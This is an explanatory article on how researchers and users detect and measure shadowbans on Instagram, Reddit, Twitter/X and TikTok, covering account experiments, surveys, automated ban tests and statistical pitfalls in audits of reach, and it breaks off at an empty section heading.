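The Markup, a US nonprofit newsroom, ran similar experiments on Instagram in February 2024 to investigate complaints that the platform was hiding posts about the Israel–Hamas war. Its reporters created 70 accounts in seven groups of ten. One group was a control, and others posted comments resembling spam or bullying, used banned hashtags, or repeated war-related comments that Instagram had previously classified as spam. Of the last two groups, one followed mainly Israeli sources and the other mainly Palestinian sources, and each posted in support of that side.

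The accounts posted photos under a hashtag that The Markup had invented, so that nobody else's posts would compete with them. The reporters checked the hashtag's page repeatedly from different accounts and recorded which photos ever appeared. Of 152 everyday photos, such as pets and plants, 148 appeared at least once during the three weeks, which gave the reporters a baseline.

Only nine of 29 photos of the war (31%) were ever visible, compared with 158 of 172 other posts (92%). The war photos were about 8.5 times as likely to stay hidden. They came from the Israeli military and showed tanks, soldiers and bombed buildings, without blood or casualties. Instagram did not notify any of the accounts.

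The reporters found no sign that Instagram was punishing accounts for taking a side. All the everyday photos from the pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian accounts appeared at least once. Falsely reporting the war photos for violations didn't reduce their visibility either. Of the first 19, two were visible before the reports and four afterwards.

Two days after the spam and bullying comments, only 24 of 37 photos from the offending accounts were visible. Visibility had also dropped, to 54 of 77 photos, on control accounts that took no part in that experiment. Without this comparison, an author with one account might well have concluded that Instagram was penalizing them. By the end, 55 of the offending accounts' 57 photos had appeared.

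The gap for war photos is too large to dismiss easily, and the Dutch current affairs program Nieuwsuur replicated the results in its own experiments, according to The Markup (2025). But the sample was small, the accounts were new, and testers ran several of them from the same devices, so Instagram may have treated them as related. The reporters did not calculate statistical significance because they could not treat their observations as independent. They also measured a hashtag page, so the results don't show how often war photos appeared in followers' feeds.

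### Why a fall in views is weak evidence

Most people who suspect a shadowban have relied on simpler signs. In the survey that Nicholas reported, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, asked users who believed a platform had shadowbanned them what first made them realize or suspect it, and let them choose up to two answers (CDT, 2022). According to Rekdal, the most common signs were a drop in engagement, content that was not visible when viewed from another account, and word from other users that they could no longer see it.

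Rekdal reports a sample of 1,205 US social media users, 274 of whom believed that a platform had shadowbanned them. The researchers set a quota for this group, so its share of the sample can't be used to estimate how common the belief is. Thakur's *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* reports that the most common suspected reason was political views, at 39%, followed by positions on social issues, at 29%.

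The users who looked from another account had better evidence than those who relied on a drop in views or likes, although the survey could not verify what they saw. Views and likes fall for many ordinary reasons. The Markup charted play counts for videos from several accounts whose owners had complained of shadowbans and found "wild fluctuations", but no conclusive pattern of suppression.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how little a drop proves. Suppose a platform restricts 2.3% of accounts. Suppose also that views halve at some point for 90% of restricted accounts and 20% of unrestricted ones. For an account whose views have halved:

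P(restricted) = (0.023 × 0.9) ÷ (0.023 × 0.9 + 0.977 × 0.2) ≈ 0.096

If an account's views halve, the chance that it is restricted is only about 10%. Out of 1,000 accounts, about 21 restricted ones would see their views halve, but so would about 195 unrestricted ones.

The 90% and 20% are invented, and real figures would differ between platforms. The 2.3% is plausible for Twitter a few years ago. A French study that Nicholas cites found detectable restrictions on nearly one in 40 of more than 2.5 million profiles. *Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023), an audit of about 25,000 US accounts, also found that shadowbans were relatively rare, and more likely for accounts that behaved like bots.

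An author with a specific reason for suspicion should start from a higher probability of restriction. If a platform restricted 20% of accounts that posted about a certain protest, the same halving of views would raise the chance that such an author was restricted to about 53%. A second sign of restriction can also raise the chance. Suppose the author from the 2.3% example is also missing from search, which happens to 80% of restricted accounts and 2% of unrestricted ones. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, the chance rises from about 10% to about 81%.

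Reddit makes extensive use of shadowbans that hide everything a user posts, but its users have a rare opportunity to check whether they have one. Users can check by posting in the community r/ShadowBan, which automatically approves posts from shadowbanned users. A bot then replies with the user's status and a list of their recent posts that have been removed.

Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted each post there as a suspicion of shadowbanning. In the decade after the community began in 2011, 52,539 users registered 94,173 suspicions. Only 3,247 of these (3.4%) came from users who were shadowbanned, and the rest were false.

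"False" here means only that the user's account was not banned as a whole. Reddit also hides individual posts without notice, so the user could still have been right that a post had disappeared. Some people may also have posted in the community out of curiosity. The researchers separately surveyed 500 users who suspected a ban. The most common sign, cited by 16%, was lower engagement than expected. Another 10.6% had noticed a removed post, and only 2.7% said that their profile was invisible to a helper or in a private browser window.

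Platforms could use figures like these to dismiss complaints. Cotter's *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, which draws on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and on their online discussions, argues that platforms benefit from the assumption that they know their own algorithms best. A blanket denial can then make users doubt what they have observed and make their criticism seem less credible to others. Cotter calls this "black box gaslighting". Thakur reports that many of the users in CDT's research often felt gaslit by companies' public denials.

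Cotter's argument is compatible with the Reddit results, because most suspicions can be wrong while some are right. A blanket denial gives the users who are right no way to prove it. Such a denial also assumes that the company's account is complete, but Cotter points out that platforms' claims to the truth are partial too. Reddit users could at least get an answer about their own account from a bot, whereas Instagram users did not yet have even Account Status when Mosseri issued his denial in 2020.

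## Testing many accounts for shadowbans

Twitter had no equivalent of Reddit's bot, but the website shadowban.eu tried to detect shadowbans from outside the platform. Anyone could enter an account name, and the site ran several checks and reported what was missing. By automating such checks, researchers could test tens of thousands of accounts and estimate how common restrictions were and which kinds of account had them.

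### How the automated tests worked

The testers ran the same kind of searches that an author can do by hand, and looked mainly for three restrictions:

- A suggestion ban keeps an account out of the names that appear as someone types in the search bar. The tester types the account's name and reads the suggestions.
- A search ban keeps the account out of search results. The tester searches for the account's posts.
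- A ghost ban hides the account's replies from other people. The tester finds a recent reply, opens the thread as a different user and looks for it.

shadowban.eu also checked for a milder restriction, which moved an account's replies behind a "Show more replies" button. All four tests appear in an early report by Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2021), *An audit of Twitter’s shadowban sanctions in the United States*.

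These tests can only find restrictions that their developers anticipated. If Twitter had ranked an account's posts lower in the home timeline but left search and replies alone, the account would have passed the tests. The tests also apply to whole accounts, so they can miss a restriction on a single post, as Galeazzi and colleagues point out.

They also cannot find a restriction that depends on the viewer. A tester adds one column to the exposure table, for a stranger with no history on the platform. A rule that hides an author only from journalists would not change that column.

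The viewer's settings can also affect whether an account appears banned. *Testimony of Carlos Monje* (Monje, 2019), given to a US Senate subcommittee on Twitter's behalf, says that anyone who turned off the company's search filter could still see the results it removed. A tester using the default settings could therefore report a ban that some users would never encounter.

### A crawl of 2.5 million profiles

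Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) conducted the first large study of these restrictions, *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*. In April 2020 they crawled more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles and compared random accounts, famous accounts, bots and deputies in the French parliament. The share of banned accounts ranged from 0.50% among the deputies to 2.34% among the random accounts. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* gives a figure of nearly one in 40 for the whole crawl, but that is the rate for the random accounts.

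The 23,358 bots in the paper's table had a lower shadowban rate than ordinary users. That is odd if the restrictions mainly targeted automated spam. One possible reason is that bots well known enough to be on a researcher's list tend to be harmless.

Twitter had blamed bugs when accounts went missing from search, so Le Merrer and colleagues tested that explanation. A bug that struck at random would give every account the same chance, p, of a ban. The number of banned accounts, k, in a group of n would then follow a binomial distribution:

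P(k banned) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For example, in a group of 1,000 accounts with p at 2.34%, the expected number of bans is 23.4, and the chance of five or fewer (0.50% or less) is about four in a million. In groups of that size, chance would almost never produce a gap as wide as the one between the deputies and the random accounts. Le Merrer and colleagues concluded that the random-bug hypothesis was statistically unlikely.

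A later paper by Ibrahim and Girmay cites the study for the claim that much of the public evidence for shadowbans "dissolves" under careful measurement, which is nearly the opposite of the study's conclusion.

The researchers' other hypothesis, borrowed from epidemiology, was that bans can spread like an infection between accounts that interact. They mapped these interactions and found that banned accounts clustered together, as the hypothesis predicts. Accounts that had interacted with a banned account had a 9.3% chance of being banned too, about four times the rate among random accounts. The comparison is slightly rough because accounts with many contacts appear more often in the first group than in a random sample.

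Le Merrer and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict bans from the features of a profile. It was right 80.6% of the time on a sample where half the accounts were banned, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Bans were therefore correlated with visible features of accounts, which is further evidence against a purely random bug.

The classifier would still be a poor shadowban detector because few accounts are banned, which is also why a halving of views is weak evidence. If 2.34% of accounts were banned and the classifier were equally accurate on banned and unbanned accounts, about ten in every eleven accounts it flagged would have no ban.

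### Why clustering does not prove a policy

The binomial test rules out a bug that affects every account independently and with equal probability. Few software faults behave like that. A fault might affect accounts that post in a certain language or signed up through a certain app. Because people tend to interact with others like themselves, such a fault could affect clusters of connected accounts.

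Suppose 22% of accounts share some feature, and a fault hides 10% of those accounts but only 0.2% of the rest. Overall, 2.36% of accounts are hidden. If people interact only with accounts of their own kind, the chance that a hidden account's neighbor is also hidden is:

(0.22 × 0.1² + 0.78 × 0.002²) ÷ 0.0236 ≈ 9.3%

So a fault without contagion can reproduce both of the study's main figures. The example's numbers are chosen to fit, and real communities are less separate than this, but it shows that clustering alone can't distinguish a fault from a policy.

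In 2018, for example, a fault in Twitter's search software filtered out 600,000 accounts because of how their followers behaved, according to Jack Dorsey, then the company's chief executive, in his *Opening Statement to the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2018). Accounts that interact with each other tend to share followers, so one would expect the affected accounts to cluster.

A statistical test would also have rejected the hypothesis that this fault hit accounts at random. *Testimony of Jack Dorsey* (2018) reports that Twitter had 335 million monthly users. A bug that hit 600,000 of them at random would affect about 0.18% of accounts, or on average roughly one of the 535 members of Congress. According to Monje, the fault affected ten Republican members. Assuming one account per member, the chance of a random bug hitting ten or more is less than one in ten million. Yet Twitter said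 that the effect was unintended and that it fixed the problem within 24 hours of identifying it.

The episode suggests that "bug" and "policy" are poor categories for explaining shadowbans. Twitter chose to use followers' behavior as a signal and only later decided that the outcome was unfair. Monje also testified that Twitter was examining how accounts were connected to those that broke its rules. Deliberately penalizing accounts for these connections would also produce clusters.

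Timing would be more informative. If bans on thousands of unrelated accounts ended on the same day, a repair or rule change would be a more likely explanation than thousands of separate decisions. If accounts tended to become restricted shortly after their contacts did, that would support the contagion hypothesis, though a fault spreading through similar accounts could produce the same pattern. Detecting either pattern requires testing the same accounts repeatedly.

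### Repeated tests of American accounts

Jaidka and colleagues tested accounts repeatedly for the audit they published in 2023. A later conference poster, Jaidka, Churina and colleagues' *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, describes the procedure in more detail. The researchers used geotagged tweets to pick 30 users from each of 1,607 US counties, then submitted the usernames to shadowban.eu. They ran the test five times between 12 June and 24 July 2020 and a sixth time on 9 June 2021. The first four runs covered about 10,000 users and the last two 50,000. Many accounts had disappeared or become inactive by the time of testing, and the published analysis used about 25,000.

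In the poster, 6.2% of accounts had a ban at least once. This is much higher than the 2.34% in the French crawl, but the two figures measure different things, because the American one accumulates over several runs and includes replies moved behind the "Show more replies" button. Most accounts were only in the last two runs. If 6.2% of these were banned at least once, the average rate per run would be between 3.1% (if no account was banned both times) and 6.2% (if the same accounts were banned both times).

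The audit found a higher rate of bans among bot-like accounts and a lower rate among verified and older ones. The clearest finding about content was that accounts that posted offensive tweets, or political tweets from either the left or the right, were more likely to have their replies "downtiered", or moved behind the button.

After adjusting for incivility, bot-like behavior and network size, the 2021 report found little sign that right-wing accounts were more likely to be shadowbanned. That adjustment helps test whether Twitter treated similar accounts differently. But if Twitter's filter and the researchers' language software both misclassified one side's posts as uncivil, adjusting for incivility would hide the resulting disparity.

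The early report is less reliable on the details. Its text lists incivility as a predictor of bans, but in its table incivility is associated with fewer search and ghost bans. The table's columns of standard errors for search bans and downtiered replies are also almost identical, which looks like a copying mistake. The 2023 article is the better source for the finding on political replies.

Even that finding may have been temporary. In their poster, Jaidka and colleagues report that the effects of content were unstable over time. For example, #Pride and #BLM were associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021. Twitter may have changed a rule or fixed a fault, or the people using those hashtags may have behaved differently. An audit from a single month could have misled readers about the following year.

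### What has happened to the data and the testers

Both studies describe Twitter before it changed its owner, its name and much of its code, so their rates shouldn't be applied to X today. The studies would also be difficult to repeat.

In February 2023, Elon Musk announced that free access to Twitter's data interface would end. DeLab's *Twitter API* describes how a research group then lost its access while using Twitter and Reddit data to build a virtual moderator. Galeazzi and colleagues, who date the restriction of academic access to June 2023, had to rely on two datasets that others had already collected.

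Reading X without an account has become harder too. *Public Nitter instance shutdown* (2024) records that on 26 January 2024 X blocked new guest accounts, which Nitter, an open-source viewer, used to fetch posts. Existing guest accounts expired after about a month. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Nitter is offline after seven years, shut down by cease-and-desist letters* reported that X's lawyers had demanded Nitter's permanent removal and that the main site had gone offline.

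The code of shadowban.eu was public, and other people adapted it. Steve-0628's *Twitter Shadowban Tests*, for example, is a copy made for two successor sites. Several companies also offer free checkers, often to advertise other products, and they disagree about what can still be detected. SocialCal's *Twitter Shadowban Checker* offers to test for search bans, suggestion bans, ghost bans and downtiered replies in about ten seconds. Kolbassen (2026), in *How to Tell if You're Shadowbanned on Twitter/X*, considers only search and suggestion bans reliably detectable.

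Kolbassen's view is more plausible, and less convenient for a company promoting its own checker. A test for ghost bans has to find a recent reply and then load the whole thread as a stranger, which X has made difficult. SuperX's *Twitter Shadowban Test* does something simpler. It fetches an account's latest posts, searches for them, and returns "Visible", "Possibly restricted" or "Unable to determine". The last result is important in a large study, because a tester without it may count every failed request as a ban.

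### Running a sound repeat

A repeat study should begin with a random sample from a defined population, because accounts whose owners suspect a shadowban can't be used to estimate the rate for everyone else. The sample could come from the election dataset that Galeazzi and colleagues used, which includes posts by about 3.8 million users. However, it would represent only people who posted about the 2024 US election, and if its collectors found those posts through search, accounts with search bans would be missing. If the sample includes thirty users per county, a national estimate has to weight each county by its number of users. Otherwise, a rural county would count as much as Los Angeles.

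If 2% of accounts are shadowbanned, a simple random sample of 1,000 accounts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. A sample of 10,000 narrows it to roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. Comparing political groups or looking for clusters requires even more accounts, because few accounts in the sample will be restricted.

The researchers should then add control accounts known to be visible, and test them in random order among the others. Several people on different devices can confirm beforehand that the controls appear in suggestions, search and replies. Any "ban" the tester reports on a control is a false alarm. A few dozen controls are too few, because even if none of n independent controls gives a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 300 controls, that is 1%, half the rate under study.

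It also helps to include accounts with known restrictions, to learn how many the tester misses. X's own restriction reports now make this possible for volunteers who are willing to share them. As the reports cover a past month, the researchers would have to run their tests first and collect the reports later. They could then correct the result:

true share = (observed share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here f is the share of visible accounts that the tester wrongly flags, and s is the share of restricted accounts that it correctly flags. If the tester flags 3% of the sample, f is 1% and s is 90%, the corrected share of restricted accounts is 0.02 ÷ 0.89, or about 2.2%. About a third of the flagged accounts would be false alarms.

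Researchers should retest every account on the same schedule, for example after an hour, a day and a week. Retesting only the accounts that failed would clear some false alarms but never find the bans that the first run missed. The time between tests also has to be longer than the testing tool stores its results. SuperX keeps each result for 15 minutes, so a second test within that time returns the first result. For the reasons shown by Ibrahim and Girmay's hourly readings, the analysis should count each account once, however many times it was tested.

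For each test, the researchers should save the time, query, search settings, viewing account and its country, and a copy of the page or raw response. They should record "missing" separately from "could not test" and report how many accounts fell into each category. Tweet Archivist sensibly treats a post that opens from its own address but doesn't appear in search as a difference between two observations, and other evidence is needed to establish the cause.

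The viewing accounts need checking as well. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), TikTok banned five of the researchers' automated accounts late in the study and another 15 after it ended. The researchers suspected a faulty proxy service, which had placed some accounts in the wrong country. If X restricted a viewing account mid-run, its searches might start returning nothing, and every author tested after that could appear shadowbanned. A visible control in every batch would reveal the problem, and the saved times would show which results to discard.

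## Measuring reach from public view counts

The automated tests of Twitter accounts could find that an account was missing from search, but they couldn't measure how many people saw its posts. View counts come closer. Twitter introduced them in 2022, and a fall in views can reflect any kind of restriction, including a demotion that leaves search and replies alone. The hard part is estimating how many views a post would otherwise have had. Auditors usually begin by adjusting for the size of the author's audience:

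views per follower = views of the post ÷ followers of its author

Reach can be measured by dividing a post's views by its author's follower count, so a post with 3,000 views from an author with 10,000 followers scores 0.3. Two recent studies, one of X and one of TikTok, used this measure and came to very different conclusions.

### Posts with links on X

Galeazzi and colleagues compared views per follower in two sets of posts. The first covers military aid to Ukraine, from November 2022 to March 2023, and the second covers the 2024 US election. The team dropped posts that had no view count or had more likes, replies or reposts than views, which must be errors. They also set aside replies, reposts and quotes, leaving 1.8 million posts about Ukraine and 7.2 million about the election. The median views per follower were:

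| What the post links to | Ukraine, 2022–23 | US election, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| A news outlet | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Another website | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| Other content on Twitter/X | 0.097 | 0.029 |
| Another social platform | 0.150 | 0.024 |

Galeazzi and colleagues estimated that, overall, posts without links had about eight times the reach of posts with external links in the Ukraine data and about four times in the election data. They concluded that the algorithm systematically penalized links. They could not inspect the algorithm, so this conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations.

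Links to the company's own content, also in the table, could serve as a placebo, because a company that wants to keep people on its site has little reason to penalize them. Yet posts with these links had a median 2.5 times lower than posts without links in the Ukraine data, and 1.9 times lower in the election data. When posts with news links are compared with posts with internal links instead of posts without links, the gap shrinks from 7.5 times to 2.9 times for Ukraine and from 4.7 times to 2.4 times for the election.

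Differences between authors may explain part of the remaining gap. News organizations and automated accounts post links all day, and their followers may scroll past most of them. In the election data, one account that stood out among the low scores posted 38 times a day and included links in 97.5% of its posts. Galeazzi and colleagues suspected an extra penalty on such accounts, but followers losing patience with so many posts could produce the same pattern.

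Comparing one author's posts with and without links would be more convincing. The follower count is nearly the same for both, so the auditor can compare views directly. The matched pairs described earlier are even better, because one author's posts could still differ in subject and timing.

### What X has said about links

X's executives have given several accounts of how the platform treats links. In October 2023, Elon Musk told users that "links don't get as much attention" and that the algorithm was meant to optimize the time people spent on X (Axios, *Musk says X discourages links in posts*, 2023).

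Two years later Nikita Bier, X's head of product, denied that X ranked posts lower for having links. Engadget's *X is testing a new way of opening links in posts* quotes his explanation that the web browser covered the post, so people who opened a link forgot to like or reply, and the system had little evidence that the post was good. X began testing a design that kept the buttons visible. Jay Baxter, an engineer at X, said in *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?* (2025) that link posts would have lower like rates even without a penalty. According to Social Media Today, Musk told a user that same month that a link with almost no description would get weak distribution.

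If Bier was right, X didn't need a rule about links to produce the gap. If people rarely like posts after opening their links, the ranking model will predict fewer likes for posts with links and give them lower scores. Auditors can't use view counts to distinguish this from a rule that cuts the score of every post with a link.

In July 2026, Bier and Musk said that X had stopped penalizing direct links more than a year earlier (Kanchwala, 2026, *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link Penalty Removed*). This implies that X had previously penalized them. It makes the interpretation of Galeazzi and colleagues more plausible, since both of their datasets predate the change, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap the penalty caused.

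As of 2026, X denies that it penalizes links. *X says link deboosting is a myth* (2026) reports that Bier answered a claim to the contrary in April with "Fake news". The public code may allow a related restriction. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick describes a 70% cut for strangers' posts that attract far more link clicks than usual, but says X has it switched off.

Posts with links may still do worse. Buffer's *Do Posts with Links Affect Content Performance on X?* (2025) analyzed 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts and found that links hurt performance. An author should therefore expect fewer views on a post with a link and compare it with other posts that have links.

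### Opinions, topics and two pairs of accounts

Galeazzi and colleagues found no systematic penalty for either political side. They inferred users' opinions from the prominent accounts they reposted or replied to, then averaged views per follower for each account. Among ordinary users, the median of these averages was 0.118 for supporters of military aid to Ukraine and 0.136 for opponents. In the election data, it was 0.049 for Trump's supporters and 0.048 for opponents.

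Their evidence on topics is weaker. In the Ukraine data, the researchers treated the medians for different topics as similar, although they ranged from 0.072 for criticism of US military support to 0.143 for reports on the war, about twice as high. They also found no political category of news outlet that outperformed all the others, but posts linking to left-wing outlets did worse in the election data.

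They also found almost no correlation between an account's views per follower and those of the accounts that interacted with it (0.13 at most). The French study of Twitter bans had found that restricted accounts clustered together, but it measured search bans and similar restrictions rather than views.

The most striking differences were between individual accounts. The Russian state broadcaster RT had a median of 0.007 views per follower, compared with 0.084 for The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news site of comparable popularity. Viewers reposted the two outlets' posts at similar rates. Galeazzi and colleagues took this as strong evidence that Twitter had reduced RT's visibility.

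However, RT was an unusual case because the European Union had banned the distribution of its content, including online, in March 2022, eight months before the first posts in the dataset. Followers in the EU would still have counted in the denominator even if they could not open the posts. If 40% of RT's followers were in the EU, blocking them would have lowered a score of 0.084 to about 0.050. The ban alone could explain the whole gap only if about 92% of RT's potential views came from the EU.

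Twitter had also announced in 2020 that it would stop recommending posts from state-affiliated media, so RT's low score probably does reflect suppression, but at least some of it was disclosed. The score is more useful as a check that view counts can reflect a known restriction than as evidence of a secret one.

The audiences differed too. The Kyiv Independent launched in November 2021, so its followers had started following it recently, many of them presumably for news of the war. RT had been gaining followers for more than a decade, and some of them had surely stopped using Twitter. The similar repost rates can't rule this out because followers who never open the app aren't counted as viewers.

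For the election, Galeazzi and colleagues reported 0.13 views per follower for Donald Trump and 0.03 for Kamala Harris. Musk had endorsed Trump, so users had some reason to suspect a boost. But the dataset contains 467 posts from Harris and 223 from Trump. If an audience gives a politician a fixed amount of attention each day, posting about twice as often would halve the views of each post. That could account for about half of the fourfold gap. Views from curious people who followed neither candidate could account for more.

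Trump's posts received 2.5 reposts per 1,000 views, compared with 4.3 for Harris's. The researchers suggested that high visibility despite a less active audience might indicate intervention by the algorithm. One would also expect a low repost rate if many of the viewers were not supporters, however they came to see the posts.

### Why larger accounts look suppressed

Dividing by followers assumes that an account with ten times as many followers should get ten times as many views. In practice, large accounts have more inactive followers, and strangers supply many of the views. Ibrahim and Girmay estimated how views grew with followers among TikTok accounts that posted about Trump. Views rose roughly as followers to the power 0.73, so:

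views per follower ∝ followers^0.73 ÷ followers = followers^−0.27

For an account ten times larger, the score is multiplied by 10^−0.27, or about 0.54. The larger account scores 46% lower without any suppression.

The problem was worse on Israel and Palestine because the exponent was close to zero. TikTok shows most videos to people who don't follow the creator, so a large following did little to increase views. With an exponent of zero, the median pro-Palestinian account, which was 3.6 times as large as the median pro-Israel one, would score 72% lower.

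Auditors can avoid this by modeling view counts with follower count as one of the predictors and estimating from the data how strongly the two are related. But if the platform suppresses mainly large accounts, the model's estimate of the normal effect of account size will include part of that suppression.

### Counting the same video 184 times

Ibrahim and Girmay checked the public counters of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour between 3 and 28 April 2026, collecting 556,946 readings. They selected accounts on both sides of three subjects: Trump, Israel and Palestine, and US immigration enforcement. They used votes from three language models to decide which videos were on topic, and assigned each video the political side of its account. Immigration had only 21 usable videos, too few to support a conclusion.

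A video's view count at 3 p.m. is nearly the same as its count at 2 p.m., so the second reading adds very little information. Pooling all the hourly readings to compare the sides made the difference in views per follower look overwhelming, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ on Israel and Palestine.

The design effect measures how much this repetition inflates the sample. It uses the same formula as the earlier correction for journalists in one newsroom. The 940 on-topic videos had 173,050 readings, or about 184 each, and the correlation between readings of the same video was 0.98:

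design effect = 1 + (184 − 1) × 0.98 ≈ 180

effective sample = 173,050 ÷ 180 ≈ 960

The 173,050 rows therefore carry about as much information as 960 independent readings, roughly one per video.

Ignoring the repetition makes the p-value far too small. Suppose the difference is really one standard error, which chance alone would equal or exceed 32% of the time. Treating each observation as 180 separate ones divides the standard error by √180, or about 13.4. The same difference then looks like 13.4 standard errors, with a p-value of around 10⁻⁴⁰.

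Keeping one reading per video is still not enough. At the video level, the differences had p-values of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Trump and 4 × 10⁻⁴ for Israel and Palestine, but videos from one account share an author, a style and a following, and some accounts post far more than others. The median account supplied five videos on a subject, but one supplied 164, more than half of its side's total. A comparison of videos would have depended heavily on that account.

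Ibrahim and Girmay therefore divided the highest count for each video by the account's followers and used the account's median, which limits the influence of viral videos. They cite another analysis of videos about Gaza in which pro-Palestinian videos had mean views nearly five times higher than pro-Israel videos, but a lower median.

With one value per account, the apparent difference in reach disappeared (p = 0.71 for Trump and 0.81 for Israel and Palestine). This is consistent with the pooled test's 95% false-positive rate.

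Using each video's highest recorded view count instead of its average also reduces the distortion from first recording most pro-Israel videos days after they were posted. Suppose two videos each gain 10,000 views at a steady rate over 100 hours, then gain no more. An auditor who tracks the first from the start until it stops gaining views will record an average of about 5,000. If the auditor finds the second after 128 hours, every reading will be 10,000, so its average will make it look twice as popular even though both videos have the same highest count.

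Limiting the analysis to videos collected within a day of posting didn't change the result, and neither did limiting it to videos in English. The English-only test can't rule out that TikTok showed Arabic videos to fewer people, though, because it excludes those videos.

### An engagement gap with two explanations

Videos from anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts did earn more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from opposing accounts, but about the same number of comments. In a random pairing of opposing accounts, the anti-Trump account would have higher engagement about 75% of the time, and the pro-Palestinian account about 82% of the time.

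Ibrahim and Girmay think a more engaged audience explains this better than suppression does, but they acknowledge that high engagement doesn't exclude suppression. In some cases, suppression would even cause high engagement. Suppose 1,000 supporters see a video and 20% of them like it, while 9,000 other people see it and 2% like it. The video gets 380 likes from 10,000 views, or 3.8%. If the platform hides it from 8,000 of the others, it gets 220 likes from 2,000 views, and its like rate rises to 11%.

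This is the same ambiguity as in the comparison of Trump and Harris, where low engagement accompanied high reach. In both cases, the auditor needs to know who the viewers were.

### How large an effect the TikTok study could have missed

Ibrahim and Girmay expressed the gap in reach as Cliff's delta, the chance that an account from one side has greater reach than an account from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. It is zero if neither side tends to have greater reach, and one if every account on the first side has greater reach than every account on the second. A positive value here means greater reach for the pro-Trump or pro-Israel side.

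| Subject | Accounts | Delta for reach | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 31 | 0.08 | −0.34 to 0.49 |
| Israel and Palestine | 25 | 0.06 | −0.41 to 0.51 |

The intervals exclude deltas above about 0.5. The study had a 76–89% chance of detecting a true delta of 0.6, but only a 63–70% chance of detecting one of 0.5, and a lower chance still for smaller effects.

Their second analysis compared individual videos, adjusting for followers and age and accounting for similarity among videos from the same account. Pro-Trump videos had an estimated 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6. Pro-Israel videos had an estimated 1.6 times as many views as pro-Palestinian ones, with an interval from 0.45 to 5.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

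Ibrahim and Girmay note that the Trump estimate points "toward the establishment side rather than against the oppositional one". But comparing two sides can't distinguish a boost for one from a penalty on the other, because both produce the same ratio. The study gives good reason to reject the very high certainty of the pooled result, but much weaker reason to believe that TikTok treated the two sides equally, since a threefold difference in views would fit within either interval.

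Their protocol for later audits has five parts:

1. Analyze independent units, and report the design effect and effective sample size before any pooled test.
2. State what the independent unit is. If the suspected restriction applies to posts, use a model that allows for several posts from one account.
3. Adjust for account size, video age, language and region before attributing a gap to politics.
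4. Fix the set of analyses in advance and publish all the results.
5. Report the test's power and the range of effects it can exclude. Reserve claims about causes for randomized experiments on the platform.

The study of X by Galeazzi and colleagues falls short on the first two. They treated millions of posts as independent when they compared posts with and without links, so their tiny p-values mean little. Their comparison of political sides is more reliable because it used one average per account. The link gap could still be real, but its size and its persistence across two datasets are better evidence for it than the p-values.

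### The dispute over TikTok hashtags

The Network Contagion Research Institute's 2023 comparison of TikTok and Instagram counted posts, an even more indirect measure than views. The institute borrowed the method from TikTok, which had compared hashtags on the two platforms in November to defend itself against accusations of anti-Israel bias. In December, the institute looked up 60 hashtags on Instagram and on TikTok's page for advertisers. It expected up to two Instagram posts for each TikTok post, based on how many users each platform had.

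The ratio was 11 to 1 for hashtags about the Uyghurs, 15 to 1 for Taiwan and 38 to 1 for Tibet. The imbalance was reversed for hashtags supporting Kashmir, which had over 600 times as many posts on TikTok. The institute thought it hard to imagine activity on that scale without TikTok's knowledge and consent.

The Cato Institute had objected to the different ages of the platforms and their users. Ibrahim and Girmay write that critics also answered with placebo hashtags, but Cato didn't test any. The closest thing to a placebo test is in Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics*, which went back to the institute's own comparison hashtags. Taken together, the political ones had 2.6 Instagram posts for each TikTok post, but the individual ratios varied widely:

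| Hashtag | Instagram posts per TikTok post |
|---|---|
| #Potus | 19.4 |
| #ProLife | 6.8 |
| #HarryStyles | 3.8 |
| #Trump2024 | 0.6 |

The ratio for #Potus was higher than those for Taiwan and the Uyghurs, though nobody had accused Beijing of suppressing #Potus. Ratios of 11 or 15 are therefore weak evidence of suppression. Tibet's ratio of 38 still stands out, but Cato's point about the age of the platforms applies most strongly to Tibet.

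In WNYC Studios' *News and Views of War Through the Lens of TikTok*, the journalist Drew Harwell responded to critics who had accused TikTok of promoting #freePalestine over #standwithIsrael. He pointed out that #freePalestine also had about 40 times as many posts as #standwithIsrael on Facebook and 26 times as many on Instagram. This comparison makes a bias peculiar to TikTok less likely, but it doesn't test the claims about China.

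Post counts also can't separate what people upload from what the platform shows. In *TikTok Editorial Analysis*, Schneier (2024) first described the institute's methodology as sound, then noted that readers disagreed. One of them, J. Nathan Matias, who studies platform algorithms, commented that the platforms have different users, who may post about different things, so the counts can't establish that an algorithm is biased.

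The number of posts can be a misleading measure of reach. According to Reason, TikTok said that #standwithIsrael had fewer videos than #freePalestine but 68% more views per video in the United States. Similarly, the abundance of posts supporting Kashmir doesn't show how many people saw them, because someone could have used bots to publish millions of videos that hardly anyone watched.

TikTok then stopped users from searching its advertisers' page for specific hashtags, even harmless ones, according to Associated Press' *TikTok restricts tool used by researchers*. In Engadget's *TikTok pulled a hashtag-tracking feature researchers used to study the platform*, a TikTok spokesperson said that some people had misused the search to draw inaccurate conclusions. The Network Contagion Research Institute said the change made its findings impossible to replicate. For its next study, the institute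 created accounts that imitated 16-year-old Americans and recorded what the platforms showed those accounts.

### Restrictions on a small group of viewers

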